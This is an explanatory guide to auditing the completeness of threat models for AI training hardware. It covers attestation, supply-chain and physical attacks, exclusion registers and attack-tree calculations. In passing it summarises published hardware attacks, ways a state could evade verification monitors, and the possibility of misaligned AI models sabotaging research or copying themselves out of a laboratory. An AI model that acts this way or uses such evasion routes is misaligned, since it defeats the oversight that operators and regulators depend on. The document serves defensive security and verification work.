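# Auditing Whether a Threat Model for AI Training Hardware Is Complete

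## Training hardware, subversion and threat models

A threat model for AI training hardware describes what needs protection in the machines that train an AI model, who might attack it, how those attacks could succeed, and what counters each one. Developers train the largest models on thousands of specialised chips, which fill whole buildings and work as one computer for weeks or months. The resulting model is valuable, so an outsider may want to steal or sabotage it. Researchers are also preparing for agreements between states that would limit such training, under which the owner of the machines may have something to hide.

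An auditor of a threat model has to check whether its countermeasures work and whether it leaves out any attacks. Existing security standards help only in part. *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, surveys the most widely used ones. Its main finding is that none were designed for AI training, so laboratories and data-centre operators either treat a training cluster like any other data centre or improvise.

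### From the chip to the outside world

Accelerators do the arithmetic of training. These chips, such as graphics processing units (GPUs) and Google's Tensor Processing Units, perform enormous numbers of simple calculations in parallel. High-bandwidth memory, in the same package as the processor, supplies it with data much faster than ordinary memory could. During training, this memory holds the data in use, the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and the gradients (which training uses to adjust the weights). An attacker who can read or change this memory can therefore read or change the model.

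A server holds several accelerators and the ordinary processors that run its operating system. Most of its parts run firmware, low-level software that starts and controls a device. In *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Guo and Tomlinson (2026) rank attacks on firmware among the most significant threats to an AI data centre. Firmware runs beneath the operating system with high privileges, and a malicious version can survive reinstalling the operating system or replacing the disk.

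Each server also contains a second, much smaller computer called the baseboard management controller (BMC), which administrators use to monitor, restart and repair the server remotely. The BMC has its own network connection, runs independently of the operating system, and can change start-up settings and install firmware. An attacker who controls it can therefore operate below the level that the server's own security software can observe. The Foundation for American Innovation warns that a compromise in these management systems can spread across a cluster.

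Many AI data centres add a data processing unit (DPU), a card with its own processor that takes over networking, encryption and security checks from the server. The card is meant to shield the server, but it can also be used to attack it. In *bootkit in front of a bootkit*, Lyakhov, a researcher at the security company Eclypsium, describes bypassing the check that should admit only approved start-up software on an NVIDIA BlueField-3 card. He then installed the first known bootkit for a DPU (malicious code that loads before the operating system) and used the card to attack the server's memory. A threat model should therefore list DPUs as possible targets as well as countermeasures.

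A link such as NVIDIA's NVLink connects accelerators directly within a rack, and a fast network such as InfiniBand connects servers in different racks. Accelerators use these links constantly during training because each must exchange gradients with the others. Engineers call this internal traffic "east-west" and the traffic that enters or leaves the building "north-south". Security staff have traditionally concentrated on inspecting traffic at the north-south boundary. East-west traffic in a training cluster is so heavy that the usual inspection tools may not keep up.

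Training data comes in across the boundary, and finished models go out. Checkpoints, the copies of a half-trained model that operators save so that a run can resume after a fault, need particular care because they are portable. The boundary does not always follow the walls of a single building. Guo and Tomlinson note that Microsoft links data centres in different places with dedicated fibre so that they can train together. Gradients that would once have stayed inside one building then travel over long-distance cables.

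### What an attacker wants from the hardware

Subversion means making training hardware act against its owner, or against an agreed rule, without being noticed. The attacker may aim to alter the result, steal what the machines process, or run or hide work that a rule forbids.

An attacker who alters the result wants the cluster to produce a different model from the one its developer intended, perhaps one that is less accurate or has a hidden behaviour. *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (Smith and Ingram, 2025) names hardware Trojans as one route. These are malicious changes to a chip's circuit. A Trojan in an accelerator could corrupt a model or plant a backdoor, a response that appears only when the attacker supplies a trigger. Guo and Tomlinson cite research in which attackers disturbed a GPU's memory, which changed a model and substantially reduced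 its accuracy.

Hardware that nobody has tampered with also produces errors, which makes subversion harder to detect. Some defective chips pass the manufacturer's tests and later return wrong answers with no error message, a fault called silent data corruption. In the largest clusters, some piece of hardware fails every day, sometimes every hour. A single wrong number is therefore weak evidence of an attacker, and a patient attacker could try to make tampering look like ordinary faults.

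Theft does not corrupt the trained model, so checking the model will not reveal the theft. Smith and Ingram describe an attack in which someone with physical access to a GPU recovered an entire neural network from the unencrypted traffic between the GPU and the rest of the machine. Data can also leak through carelessness. If an operator does not clear an accelerator's memory between jobs, the next customer may find remnants of the previous customer's data.

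The third aim, running or hiding work that breaks a rule, may involve no fault in the hardware. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider a state or company that has accepted limits on large-scale AI work and wants to evade them. It could describe its declared work falsely, or describe it honestly and hope that nobody notices a breach. It could also run undeclared work, either on a cluster that inspectors know about or on a secret one. In all these cases the chips do what their owner wants. A threat model that treats the owner as the victim will miss all of these attacks, even if it covers theft and sabotage thoroughly.

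### Who wants an audit

A developer of frontier models worries about theft of weights, sabotage of a training run, and flaws in the underlying hardware and firmware. The Foundation for American Innovation counts highly capable states and sophisticated insiders among the likely attackers. It also notes that few companies supply AI hardware, so a developer has limited leverage when it asks them for evidence.

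Customers who rent a cluster have to worry about its operators. Guo and Tomlinson describe a three-way "trust dilemma" in shared data centres, where users want their data kept private, model owners want their weights safe, and operators fear malicious code from users. Each party is a possible attacker in another's threat model, so a list of threats written for one party cannot simply be reused for the others.

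A regulator mainly fears that a company will give a false or incomplete account of what it did with its machines. A rival state shares that fear, but it may also fall behind if it holds back while the other side cheats, and inspectors it lets in may steal its secrets. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) reflects both of these additional concerns in its requirements for a monitoring device at the edge of a data centre. The inspected side must not be able to smuggle significant amounts of information past the device, and the inspecting side must not be able to extract proprietary information through it.

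Two terms from computer security describe the parties in all these relationships. The prover runs the hardware and makes claims about it, and the verifier checks those claims. The prover is the cloud operator when the verifier is a customer, and usually the company under inspection when the verifier is a regulator. When two states inspect each other, each is both prover and verifier.

### Where the checking starts

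A verifier can seldom take a machine apart, so it relies on evidence the machine produces. One form is attestation, a signed statement by a device about its identity and the code it runs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), drawing on a RAND report, outlines the process for NVIDIA's H100 accelerator. The manufacturer fuses cryptographic keys into the chip. At start-up the chip checks the signature on its firmware, a step called secure boot. It then issues an attestation report, which a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the server's main processor verifies. A TEE is a protected area of a processor meant to keep code and data safe from the rest of the machine.

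This sequence has to begin with a component that nothing else checks, called the root of trust. All later checks assume that it behaves correctly. If an attacker has copied the fused keys, a false report can carry a valid signature.

How much this matters depends on who the verifier is. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) notes that TEEs are fast but require the verifier to trust the hardware vendor. A commercial customer may accept that, but a state may not if the vendor is based in a rival state. Building a chip that both sides trust is difficult. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey by Ilhan and colleagues, which found that no single technique for checking a chip's design and manufacture is sufficient against a highly capable adversary.

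One proposal avoids the need for a shared trusted processor. A device at the edge of the data centre computes hashes, short fingerprints of the traffic, and sends only those to the verifier. Passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre without any computation, let the prover confirm that nothing else travels along the link to the verifier. The root of trust is then a physical process that both sides understand. The scheme covers only traffic that goes through the fibres, so a tap on the north-south links makes it hard to get the results of a forbidden computation out of the data centre but does not stop the computation itself.

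### Two kinds of coverage

The usual vocabulary for threats comes from the Common Criteria (2017), an international standard for evaluating the security of computing products. It defines a threat as an adverse action that a threat agent performs on an asset. If a technician copies model weights from a storage server, the technician is the threat agent, the copying is the adverse action and the weights are the asset. A countermeasure is anything that prevents, detects or limits an attack. It can counter a threat without eliminating it, by making the attack harder, deterring the attacker or revealing the damage in time. A threat model also has to specify how capable an attacker it assumes, and its author will often arrange the attacks as an attack tree, a diagram with the attacker's goal at the root.

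Suppose a family going on holiday lists the ways a burglar could get into their house: the front door, the back door and the ground-floor windows. They note a lock for each entry, test every lock, and find that all of them hold. The family has full coverage of the listed attacks, meaning that every attack in the threat model has a countermeasure. But the list omits a cellar hatch behind the woodpile, and testing the locks again will not reveal it. The family therefore lacks coverage of the attack space, which requires every possible attack to appear in the threat model. Walking round the house with the architect's plan would reveal the hatch, but not the spare key that a former lodger still has, because the plan shows only walls and openings.

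The Common Criteria set out how an auditor can check, line by line, that listed attacks are covered. Each threat must have at least one security objective that addresses it, and each objective must trace back to something in the problem definition. A written justification must then show that meeting the objectives would counter the threats. Checking that a countermeasure works as its maker claims is a separate task that requires testing. Some of these judgements are difficult, but the list is finite, so the auditor can finish the check.

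The Common Criteria do not evaluate whether the listed threats cover the attack space, which is the hard question. The standard treats the definition of the security problem, including the list of threats, as "axiomatic", so an evaluator takes it as given. The Common Criteria (2022) keep both the tracing and the conclusion that all threats are countered, where "all" means all those in the definition. A product can therefore pass an honest evaluation and still be vulnerable to an attack that nobody listed. The 2017 text advises authors to spend significant resources on defining the problem well, and it warns owners to check that the problem in the document matches their own.

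The data-centre monitoring device designed by Cankaya and colleagues shows the same gap. It closes several hidden channels, including spare fields in network messages, the timing of those messages and unusual properties of the light in the fibre. It leaves others open. Cankaya and colleagues leave messages hidden in the text that users send to a model to future research, and they expect rules to limit data that nobody can verify, such as temperature readings from the chips. A concealed radio transmitter would bypass the device, which they acknowledge, and they assume that someone else monitors the site physically. A threat model for a whole cluster that included only the channels the device closes, and omitted that assumption, would have a countermeasure for every threat it listed but no defence against the transmitter.

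Omitting one attack from a threat model can weaken verification more than that attack's share of the list suggests. Baker and colleagues reason that a verification scheme is about as likely to catch a violation as its weakest part is, because a cheat who wants to escape detection will choose that part. For example, a threat model might list 40 attacks, with countermeasures that catch each one 95 per cent of the time. If it omits a forty-first attack that nothing detects, an attacker who knows of that attack and can afford it can use it with no risk of being caught, even if the detection rate for the other 40 rises to 99 per cent. Baker and colleagues add that a cheat may accept more risk elsewhere if the weakest part is expensive to exploit.

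Dividing the possibilities into logically exhaustive categories helps make a threat model more complete, but it can still leave gaps. Baker and colleagues divide large-scale computing into declared and undeclared use, and any piece of work must be one or the other. However, they note that a cheat could commit a small violation in each category, neither of which counts as large-scale, and combine the two into a large one. They propose leaving a margin, for instance by setting the threshold for each category at half that of the overall rule.

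## Setting the scope: assets, life cycle and attacker

The Common Criteria take the list of threats as given, so an auditor has to question that list, and the best place to start is with what its author left out. An author who forgets one attack omits a single leaf of the attack tree, an action the author does not split further, but a decision about scope can remove a whole branch and may take up only a sentence in the introduction. If the author rules out physical access, the tree will not include opening a server, putting a recorder on a cable or bribing a technician, however carefully the author treats everything else.

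An auditor who starts with a long table of attacks and countermeasures may end up judging it by its own categories. It is safer to first list the assets, stages of the hardware's life, attackers and trusted components that the threat model ought to include, and then compare the threat model against that list.

### Assets

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines assets unusually broadly. SL5, or Security Level 5, is the research organisation RAND's term for security that could plausibly stop the most capable states. The assets are a laboratory's most powerful models, the research and software that would help a rival build similar ones, the data that goes into the models and the answers that come out. The standard's goal is to keep all of these secret, unaltered and available.

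Each item on that list adds attacks. If the author protects only the weights, the tree leaves out attackers who poison the training data or who collect a model's answers and train a copy on them. The choice of assets can also affect how the building is constructed, because Thiergart and colleagues borrow from the US government's construction rules for rooms that hold classified information, and how many of those rules apply depends on the assets. Protecting weights and cryptographic keys from theft requires one subset of the rules, while guarding against sabotage, stolen research ideas and AI systems that act on their own may require another.

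Computing capacity can itself be an asset. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes building thousands of small circuits into each accelerator that stop it from working without a recent licence. They are meant to prevent unauthorised use of 10,000 or more chips, whatever the chips are computing. Petrie also requires that nobody can exploit the circuits to block legitimate users, leak data or falsify results. An auditor should look for that requirement in any threat model, because an attacker can turn hardware added as a countermeasure against its owner.

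### The life of the hardware

Many parties handle accelerators and servers before and after they are used to train a model. A threat model that begins when the machine is switched on leaves out anything done to it earlier. The usual life cycle stages are design, fabrication, packaging, shipping, installation, operation, repair and disposal. For each stage, the auditor can ask who holds the hardware and what evidence the next holder receives about its condition.

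During design and fabrication, an attacker can change the circuit itself, and every later owner receives the altered chip as if it were genuine. Packaging joins the processor to its memory and other parts, so an attacker could substitute one of them at that stage. During shipping, carriers and warehouses handle the finished machines. Guo and Tomlinson list states among the actors who may plant backdoors in servers, accelerators and network equipment, and they describe the supply chain for AI hardware as concentrated and poorly secured.

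A design change can move risk from one stage of the life cycle to another. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) proposes FlexHEG, a monitoring processor in a protective enclosure that would let developers prove how they use their accelerators. Building the monitor into the main chip makes it harder for an attacker to divert accelerators before they have the monitor. Adding it after manufacture can bring it to existing accelerators sooner, but the steps between the factory and installation then need extra protection. A threat model written for the built-in version would lack those steps.

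Repair and disposal are easy to forget because the machine is no longer doing valuable work. Repair gives someone a legitimate reason to open the case, and is an exception to the usual advice to keep systems closed. The next owner of a discarded accelerator has unlimited time with the chip, unsupervised. If the chip still holds a signing key that verifiers accept, they may be able to extract it and forge attestation reports for machines still in service.

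### The attacker

Budgets are the most conspicuous part of an attacker definition, but they can mislead because attackers with similar budgets can have very different resources. Thiergart and colleagues assume an operation comparable to 1,000 people with expertise years ahead of public knowledge, who spend years on the attack with up to $1 billion. They can also draw on a state's infrastructure and on access built up over decades. Petrie's main attacker also has about $1 billion, but is a secret non-state project with hardware expertise.

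The two trees are quite different despite the similar sums, because the attackers start with different access. The SL5 attacker has to reach the laboratory's machines through its staff, suppliers, networks or buildings. Petrie's attacker already has the chips, perhaps through theft or smuggling, and wants to unlock them. Opening a chip and altering its circuits is therefore the obvious first step in Petrie's tree, but only one distant possibility in the SL5 tree.

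Petrie adds a stronger attacker, a state that holds the chips and attacks them openly. Such a state may have helped design or make the chips, and may know unpublished weaknesses in cryptography, so the scope also includes sabotage at the factory and forged licences. The threshold of 10,000 chips narrows the scope, because it lets Petrie discount attacks that need weeks of laboratory work on every chip. That is reasonable for an off-switch, but it would be a mistake in a threat model for attestation, where extracting the key from one chip may be enough.

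A threat model that assumes a weaker attacker lists fewer attack routes. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) addresses organised cybercrime and insiders. It lists 262 security controls against 31 attack routes, which RAND selected because they are highly feasible. RAND expects an organisation to put the controls in place within six to twelve months. A company that adopts all 262 has good reason to feel safer from criminals, but it cannot infer that the routes outside those 31 are closed to a state.

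Attackers also differ in how much they mind being caught. *Security Against Covert Adversaries*, by Aumann and Lindell, describes an attacker who cheats only if the chance of being caught and the penalty for it are low enough. Low-trust verification, in which rival states check each other without any chip that both trust, relies on this idea. A state that wants the benefits of an agreement has to hide its breaches and fails if the other side discovers even one, whereas an attacker who does not care about exposure can try as often as it likes.

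The condition for deterrence is simple. Let *p* be the probability of detection, *C* the cost of being caught and *G* the gain the attacker expects. Cheating does not pay if

*p* × *C* > *G*.

Suppose that an attacker gains 100 units by cheating and loses 1,000 if caught (all numbers here are invented). Any chance of detection above 10 per cent will then deter the attacker. A verifier checks one in every 1,000 records of a cluster's activity, chosen at random, and a forbidden training run leaves 5,000 records. If forbidden records are recognisable on inspection, the chance of catching the run is 1 − 0.999^5000, or about 99 per cent. But an attacker whose cheating leaves only one record, for example by smuggling out a signing key, has a 0.1 per cent chance of being caught, which is too low to deter them.

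The definition has other weak points. An inconsistent record does not show whether someone cheated or a chip malfunctioned, and large clusters malfunction constantly. If a state can blame the hardware, being caught does it less harm. A state can also build a copy of the verification equipment, rehearse in private and use only the attacks that worked, so the real probability of detection may be lower than in open testing. Finally, a state may stop caring about the agreement.

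Petrie and Aarne build that last possibility into their design. Their appendix on threat models separates domestic oversight, treaty verification, treaty enforcement and the protection of AI systems. For checking what a developer has already done, they consider an enclosure that shows signs of tampering sufficient, since it discourages an attacker who wants to stay hidden. A promise about future use needs more, because the owner could break the monitor and carry on, so they want the enclosure to disable the accelerator permanently when someone attacks it.

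| Attacker | Starting position | Branches the definition adds | Branches it removes |
|---|---|---|---|
| State operation in the SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues | Outside the laboratory | Insiders, suppliers, break-ins, network attacks, poisoned data | Rule-breaking by the laboratory itself |
| Secret non-state project in the off-switch design by Petrie | Holds the chips | Altering or disturbing circuits on many chips | Unlocking small numbers of chips |
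| State in the same design | Holds the chips, may have helped make them | Sabotage in design and fabrication, secret code-breaking | Unlocking small numbers of chips |
| Covert adversary | Owns and runs the cluster | False declarations, hidden work, tampering that leaves no trace | Open defiance |
| Open attacker in the FlexHEG design by Petrie and Aarne | Owns the accelerators | Destroying the monitor and continuing to compute | None, but the enclosure must now react as well as record |

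The laboratory is the victim in the first row, and a cluster's owner is the suspect in the fourth. If a threat model has no branch for misconduct by the owner, the auditor should check whether the author left it out deliberately. Leaving it out is sensible for a company protecting its models but not for a regulator.

### Components that the author trusts

The author of a threat model can't question everything, so they have to assume that some components are trustworthy. The auditor should list these components and then read what their makers promise, because anyone who relies on a product inherits its maker's exclusions.

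Thiergart and colleagues note that NVIDIA's Blackwell accelerators depend on a trusted execution environment (TEE) on the server's main processor to isolate their memory and verify their code, and that makers of commercial hardware exclude physical attacks from their threat models. One such TEE is AMD's SEV-SNP, which is meant to protect a customer's virtual machine from the server's operator. In 2025, researchers placed a device on the memory connection of servers with this kind of protection and exposed data that should have stayed encrypted. AMD accepted the result in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) but announced no fix, because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP. If an operator's threat model says that "confidential computing protects the accelerator" and the servers use SEV-SNP, this exclusion applies even if the threat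 model never mentions AMD.

Physical attacks also vary widely in cost. According to TechRadar's *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, researchers broke SEV-SNP in 2025 with a device that cost less than $50. It makes little sense to plan for an opponent with $1 billion but leave out one with $50 because a supplier excludes physical attacks. An author who wants to exclude physical attacks should therefore state what equipment, skill and time alone with the machine the excluded attacks require.

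A supplier may or may not fix a problem that its threat model excludes, so the auditor has to check each case. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes an attack on the security processor inside AMD's server chips. The attack requires physical access, and AMD places it outside the SEV-SNP threat model, but AMD still released fixes as an additional layer of defence. TechRadar reports that in September 2026 AMD declined to release fixes for another physical attack on its servers.

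### An exclusion in a NIST draft

Guo and Tomlinson state their scope early. They analyse access, management, computation and storage in the computing environment of an AI data centre. They leave out the site perimeter, the building, the systems that run power and cooling, the supply chain and personnel, which they assign to "a correlative initiative". An auditor could hardly object to this exclusion, because they state it clearly, give a reason for it and leave the omitted parts to other work.

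A few lines later, Guo and Tomlinson say they will use "AI data center" and "AI data center computing environment" interchangeably. Someone who turns directly to the chapter on threats will find a list for "AI data centers" and may take it to cover the whole site. That chapter also describes supply-chain attacks and insiders, although the introduction places suppliers and staff out of scope. The chapter on solutions addresses these threats only in part. It recommends, for example, that systems keep checking every user and device and that a hardware root of trust verify software before it runs, but it doesn't cover vetting staff or inspecting suppliers. Guo and Tomlinson acknowledge that their list of measures is not comprehensive. An auditor who ticks off "supply chain" because it appears among the threats would therefore overestimate what the draft covers.

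The document is still a first public draft. Guo and Tomlinson published it on 27 July 2026 and invited comments until 25 September, and NIST does not appear to have issued a revised version by early December. Work on the missing parts has begun. The agenda of a workshop that NIST (2026) held on 22 and 23 July includes one discussion of buildings, power, physical security and personnel, and another of the supply chain, but it does not give operators measures they can implement.

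The SL5 draft is at a similar stage and covers some of what NIST postpones, including requirements for staff, suppliers and buildings, but leaves out other things. Thiergart and colleagues published version 0.1 in March 2026, and an unofficial copy of the project's website lists an update on 4 June under the same version number. This version concentrates on measures that take years to prepare, so a laboratory may still need ordinary controls that it omits. Thiergart and colleagues also recognise that a misaligned AI model, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend, might sabotage research or copy itself out of the laboratory. They leave measures specific to that threat to later versions, noting that these overlap substantially with defences against states.

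### Optical probing of AMD chips

The excluded attack has actually happened to AMD's field-programmable gate arrays (FPGAs). An FPGA is a chip whose circuit the customer sets by loading a configuration file, which AMD's chips can accept in encrypted form. FPGAs are not used to train large models, but engineers have proposed using them in the network taps that would monitor a training cluster. Someone who could read a tap's configuration would learn how the monitoring works.

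Silicon is transparent to near-infrared light, so an attacker with the right laboratory equipment can observe a circuit through the back of the chip, away from the metal layers that usually carry protection. AMD's *Optical Probing of Readback CRC Bus* (February 2026) reports that academics used such an attack to recover configuration data from encrypted files on its 7-series FPGAs. AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* (September 2026) reports that a researcher, Antonio Saavedra, recovered part of the configuration as it passed through an internal port after decryption. Saavedra tested one model, but AMD believes that the exposure applies in principle to others in the same family that decrypt and load their files in this way.

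AMD placed both attacks outside these chips' threat model because, according to the September bulletin, the attacker needs specialised equipment and unrestricted access to the back of the silicon. AMD tells customers to maintain strong physical security and not to rely on its confidentiality guarantees against an attacker who physically possesses the chip. For higher-risk installations, it suggests enclosures that reveal or react to tampering.

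This exclusion is defensible for a product with a stated purpose, and more candid than a promise to resist everything. But it leaves work to the customer, who may never read the bulletin. It also reflects a commercial choice about a particular generation of chips. TechRadar reports that AMD has since announced chips with a protective layer of sensors bonded to the back, intended to detect physical attacks and stop the chip from starting after tampering. Samples are due in the second half of 2027, and AMD cautions that "tamper-resistant" does not mean "tamper-proof". An exclusion that was reasonable when the designer chose the part may be less reasonable once a protected alternative is on sale.

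### The register of exclusions

The auditor can record these decisions in a register with one row for each exclusion. Each row lists what the threat model leaves out, the reason, the owner (the person who must answer for the decision and revisit it) and whoever covers the gap. The example below is for an invented company that trains models on AMD servers and has promised a regulator that it will stay within a limit on training. The job titles are also invented, but the first three exclusions come from the documents above.

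| Excluded | Reason | Owner | Who covers the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers, staff, and power and cooling systems | The company started from the draft by Guo and Tomlinson, which covers only the computing environment | Head of site security | Requirements in the SL5 draft for staff and suppliers, if the company adopts them; nobody yet for power and cooling |
| Physical attacks on server memory | AMD puts them out of scope for SEV-SNP | Head of hardware | Guards and locked racks during operation; nobody during shipping and repair |
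| Misaligned AI models that sabotage work or copy themselves out | Thiergart and colleagues leave specific measures to later versions | Head of AI safety | Measures against human insiders, in part |
| Forbidden training at a site the regulator does not know about | The threat model describes one declared cluster | The regulator's chief inspector | A register of chip sales, if the regulator keeps one |

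The auditor can report each "nobody" as a finding without examining any countermeasures. The second row, for instance, shows that the company has considered physical attacks for only one of the eight stages of its servers' life cycle. The owner in the last row has to come from outside the company, because the company is the party that might cheat.

The auditor needs to check the final column with the parties it names. Suppose the company's threat model excludes theft of the configuration in its monitoring devices because AMD's chips encrypt it, while AMD's excludes attackers who possess the chip because AMD expects the customer to keep them away. Each exclusion sounds reasonable on its own, but neither threat model covers a stolen device. The auditor will notice this gap only by reading both documents and asking the party named in the final column whether it has accepted responsibility for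 the threat.

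## Building the attack tree and matching attacks to countermeasures

After settling the scope, an author lists the attacks within it. An attack tree shows which attacks are alternatives, which succeed only in combination, and which single actions, such as stealing a key, may open several routes at once. A plain list doesn't show these relations. An auditor can use the tree to make calculations and to find routes that a countermeasure leaves open.

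### From fault trees to attack trees

Safety engineers have used fault trees, which show how combinations of failed parts lead to an accident, since the 1960s. Kordy, Piètre-Cambacédès and Schweitzer, in *DAG-Based Attack and Defense Modeling* (2014), trace the security version to Weiss, who in 1991 drew a "threat logic tree" for gaining administrator rights on a Unix computer. Salter and colleagues introduced the name "attack tree" in 1998, and Schneier popularized it a year later.

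*Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) uses opening a safe as an example goal. The root is an OR node, so the attacker needs only one of its children: picking the lock, learning the combination, cutting the safe open, or arranging a faulty installation and opening it later. Eavesdropping on the combination is an AND node, because the attacker must both listen to the conversation and get the owner to say the combination.

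Schneier then gives each leaf a value, such as a cost, and passes the values up the tree. In the example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is a $20,000 bribe to the person who knows the combination. If the safe's owner paid that person more, so that a bribe would cost $80,000, the cheapest such attack would cost $60,000, because the attacker could switch to threats. A countermeasure on one leaf can raise the cost of the goal only to the cost of the next cheapest route.

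Schneier did not define precisely what a tree means, and researchers criticised the ambiguity. Mantel and Probst (2019) consider that criticism out of date, because later work supplied the definitions. *Foundations of Attack Trees* (Mauw and Oostdijk, 2005) defines an attack as a collection of basic actions, in which the same action may occur more than once. A tree is then a way of writing down a set of attacks, and two trees of different shapes are equivalent if they describe the same set. Because an author can make a tree look more thorough by adding headings and levels without adding any attacks, an auditor comparing two versions should compare their sets of attacks.

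The 2005 definition leaves out the order of the steps. *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues, 2015) adds the sequential AND, or SAND, whose children the attacker must complete in a fixed order. In the paper's example, an attacker takes control of a file server by first gaining an ordinary user's rights and then exploiting a second flaw to become administrator. Detecting the first step can let the defender prevent the second.

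Ordinary attack trees do not include the defender's actions. Kordy, Mauw and colleagues (2012), in *Attack–Defense Trees*, let any node have a child of the opposite type, so a countermeasure can be attached to an attack and a new attack to that countermeasure. In their example, a data centre protects accounts with passwords. Attackers guess passwords from a dictionary, so the company requires complicated ones, and employees then write them on notes or reuse them elsewhere. A two-column table of attacks and countermeasures has no column for the new weakness that the countermeasure creates.

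### Passing values up the tree

The rules for combining values depend on the node and the quantity. The table draws on *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg, Budde and Stoelinga, 2022), which sets out such rules for many measures.

| Node | What the attacker must do | Lowest cost | Shortest time | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | Complete any one child | Cheapest child | Fastest child | 1 minus the product of the children's chances of failure, if the attacker tries them all and they are independent |
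| AND | Complete every child, in any order | Sum of the children | Slowest child, if the steps can run at the same time | Product of the children's chances, if they are independent |
| SAND | Complete every child, in order | Sum of the children | Sum of the children | Product of the chances of each step once the earlier steps have succeeded |

The probability of success at an OR node has two common meanings, and an auditor should find out which one the author used. The formula in the table gives the chance that at least one attack works when the attacker tries all of them. The other meaning is the chance of success for the single attack most likely to work, which is the highest value among the node's children. This second meaning suits an attacker who has money for only one attempt, or who fears that each extra attempt raises the risk of exposure.

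Some quantities cannot be calculated up the tree in this way. One example from Mauw and Oostdijk is the cost of defending against every attack. Suppose that a burglar must steal a key and then use it on either the front door or the back door. Protecting the key costs 3 and protecting each door costs 2 (invented numbers). If the tree has one AND node, with the key on one side and a choice of doors on the other, the defender can protect either the key for 3 or both doors for 4, so the calculation gives 3. If the tree instead shows two separate attacks, one using the key and front door and the other the key and back door, the cheapest defence against each is to protect its door, and the sum is 4. The trees describe the same attacks but give different budgets, so an auditor should distrust a security budget added up node by node.

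### A tree for an altered training run

Suppose a developer wants to know how an attacker could alter a training run unnoticed. The root of the attack tree is an OR node with three branches, for chips, firmware and the cluster network. The chances in the table below are invented and apply with the countermeasures in place.

| Branch | Leaf | Countermeasure | Chance that the attacker succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
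| Chips (AND) | Change the accelerator's circuit before fabrication | Compare sample chips with a golden reference, a trusted design or sample | 10% |
| | Make the resulting errors appear only after factory tests and look like ordinary faults | Repeat some of the training calculations on chips from another supplier | 10% |
| Firmware (SAND) | Install altered firmware on a server | Secure boot | 50% |
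| | Hide the change from the verifier | Attestation reports | 20% |
| | Use the firmware to change the model's weights during training | Compare saved checkpoints with a repeated calculation | 20% |
| Cluster network (SAND) | Gain control of a switch or cable between servers | Locked racks and inspection of cables | 25% |
| | Change gradients in transit so that the result looks like ordinary faults | Network taps that record traffic for later checking | 20% |

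Some leaves have stronger evidence than others. In the chip branch, Smith and Ingram's account of hardware Trojans supports only the first leaf. *Attacking AI Accelerators by Leveraging Arithmetic Properties of Addition* (2026) comes closer to supporting the second. It assumes that a malicious foundry or design supplier tampers with the circuits before fabrication so that the arithmetic units wear out early. The units pass the manufacturer's tests but make errors later. However, these errors occur when a finished model is running, so the paper is better evidence for delayed faults than for an attack on training.

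Multiplying the leaves gives 1 per cent for chips (10% × 10%), 2 per cent for firmware (50% × 20% × 20%) and 5 per cent for the network (25% × 20%). If the branches are independent and the attacker tries all three, the chance of success at the root is

1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.078, or 7.8 per cent.

Now suppose that the author has forgotten the storage servers. An attacker who alters a saved checkpoint there, before the run resumes from it, has a 10 per cent chance of going unnoticed. With this fourth branch the result becomes

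1 − 0.99 × 0.98 × 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.170, or 17.0 per cent.

One missing branch has more than doubled the risk, and work on the listed branches does little to reduce it. If the developer spends heavily and halves the attacker's chance of success in each of the three known branches, the calculated risk falls from 7.8 to 4.0 per cent, but the real risk falls only from 17.0 to 13.6 per cent. Omitting an alternative can make the probability at an OR node too low, or the attacker's lowest cost too high, so it can make the system look safer than it is, but never less safe.

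The assumption of independence matters much less at the root than at the AND nodes inside the branches. However the three known branches are related, the chance that at least one succeeds lies between 5 per cent, the chance of the likeliest branch, and 8 per cent, the sum of all three. The 2 per cent for firmware assumes that success at one step does not make the next any easier. If one accomplice at the firmware supplier could help with all three steps, the chance could be as high as 20 per cent, the chance of the hardest step.

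An auditor should also check that the children of each node together account for their parent. Nishihara, Souma and colleagues (2022), in *On Validating Attack Trees with Attack Effects*, do this by writing down the effect of each attack and checking whether the children's effects together imply the parent's. If the firmware branch had only its first two leaves, their combined effect would be a server that runs altered firmware without the verifier's knowledge, which is not yet an altered training run. The threat model's author would also have put the branch at 10 per cent instead of 2. Missing steps under an AND node therefore exaggerate the danger, unlike missing alternatives under an OR node.

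### Minimal attack sets

A set of leaves is a minimal attack set if completing all of them achieves the goal and leaving out any one of them does not. The altered-training tree, as first drawn, has three such sets, one for each branch, with two, three and two leaves. Adding an unnecessary step to one of them still gives a successful attack, but not a minimal one. An auditor therefore needs only the minimal sets to decide whether the goal is reachable.

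To block the goal, the defender has to stop at least one leaf in every minimal set. In the altered-training tree, three countermeasures would be enough if each worked perfectly, for example one that always exposed altered circuits, one that always rejected altered firmware and one that kept every intruder off the network. The table lists seven countermeasures, one for each leaf, yet the attacker still has a 7.8 per cent chance of success, so the number of leaves with a countermeasure is a poor guide to whether the goal is blocked.

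Finding the minimal sets is easy when each leaf has only one parent. Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and colleagues prove that when a leaf appears in several branches, finding even one smallest successful attack is NP-hard, so no known method is fast on every large tree. Their software technique stores the tree's logic in a compact diagram and usually works in practice.

### When every leaf has a countermeasure

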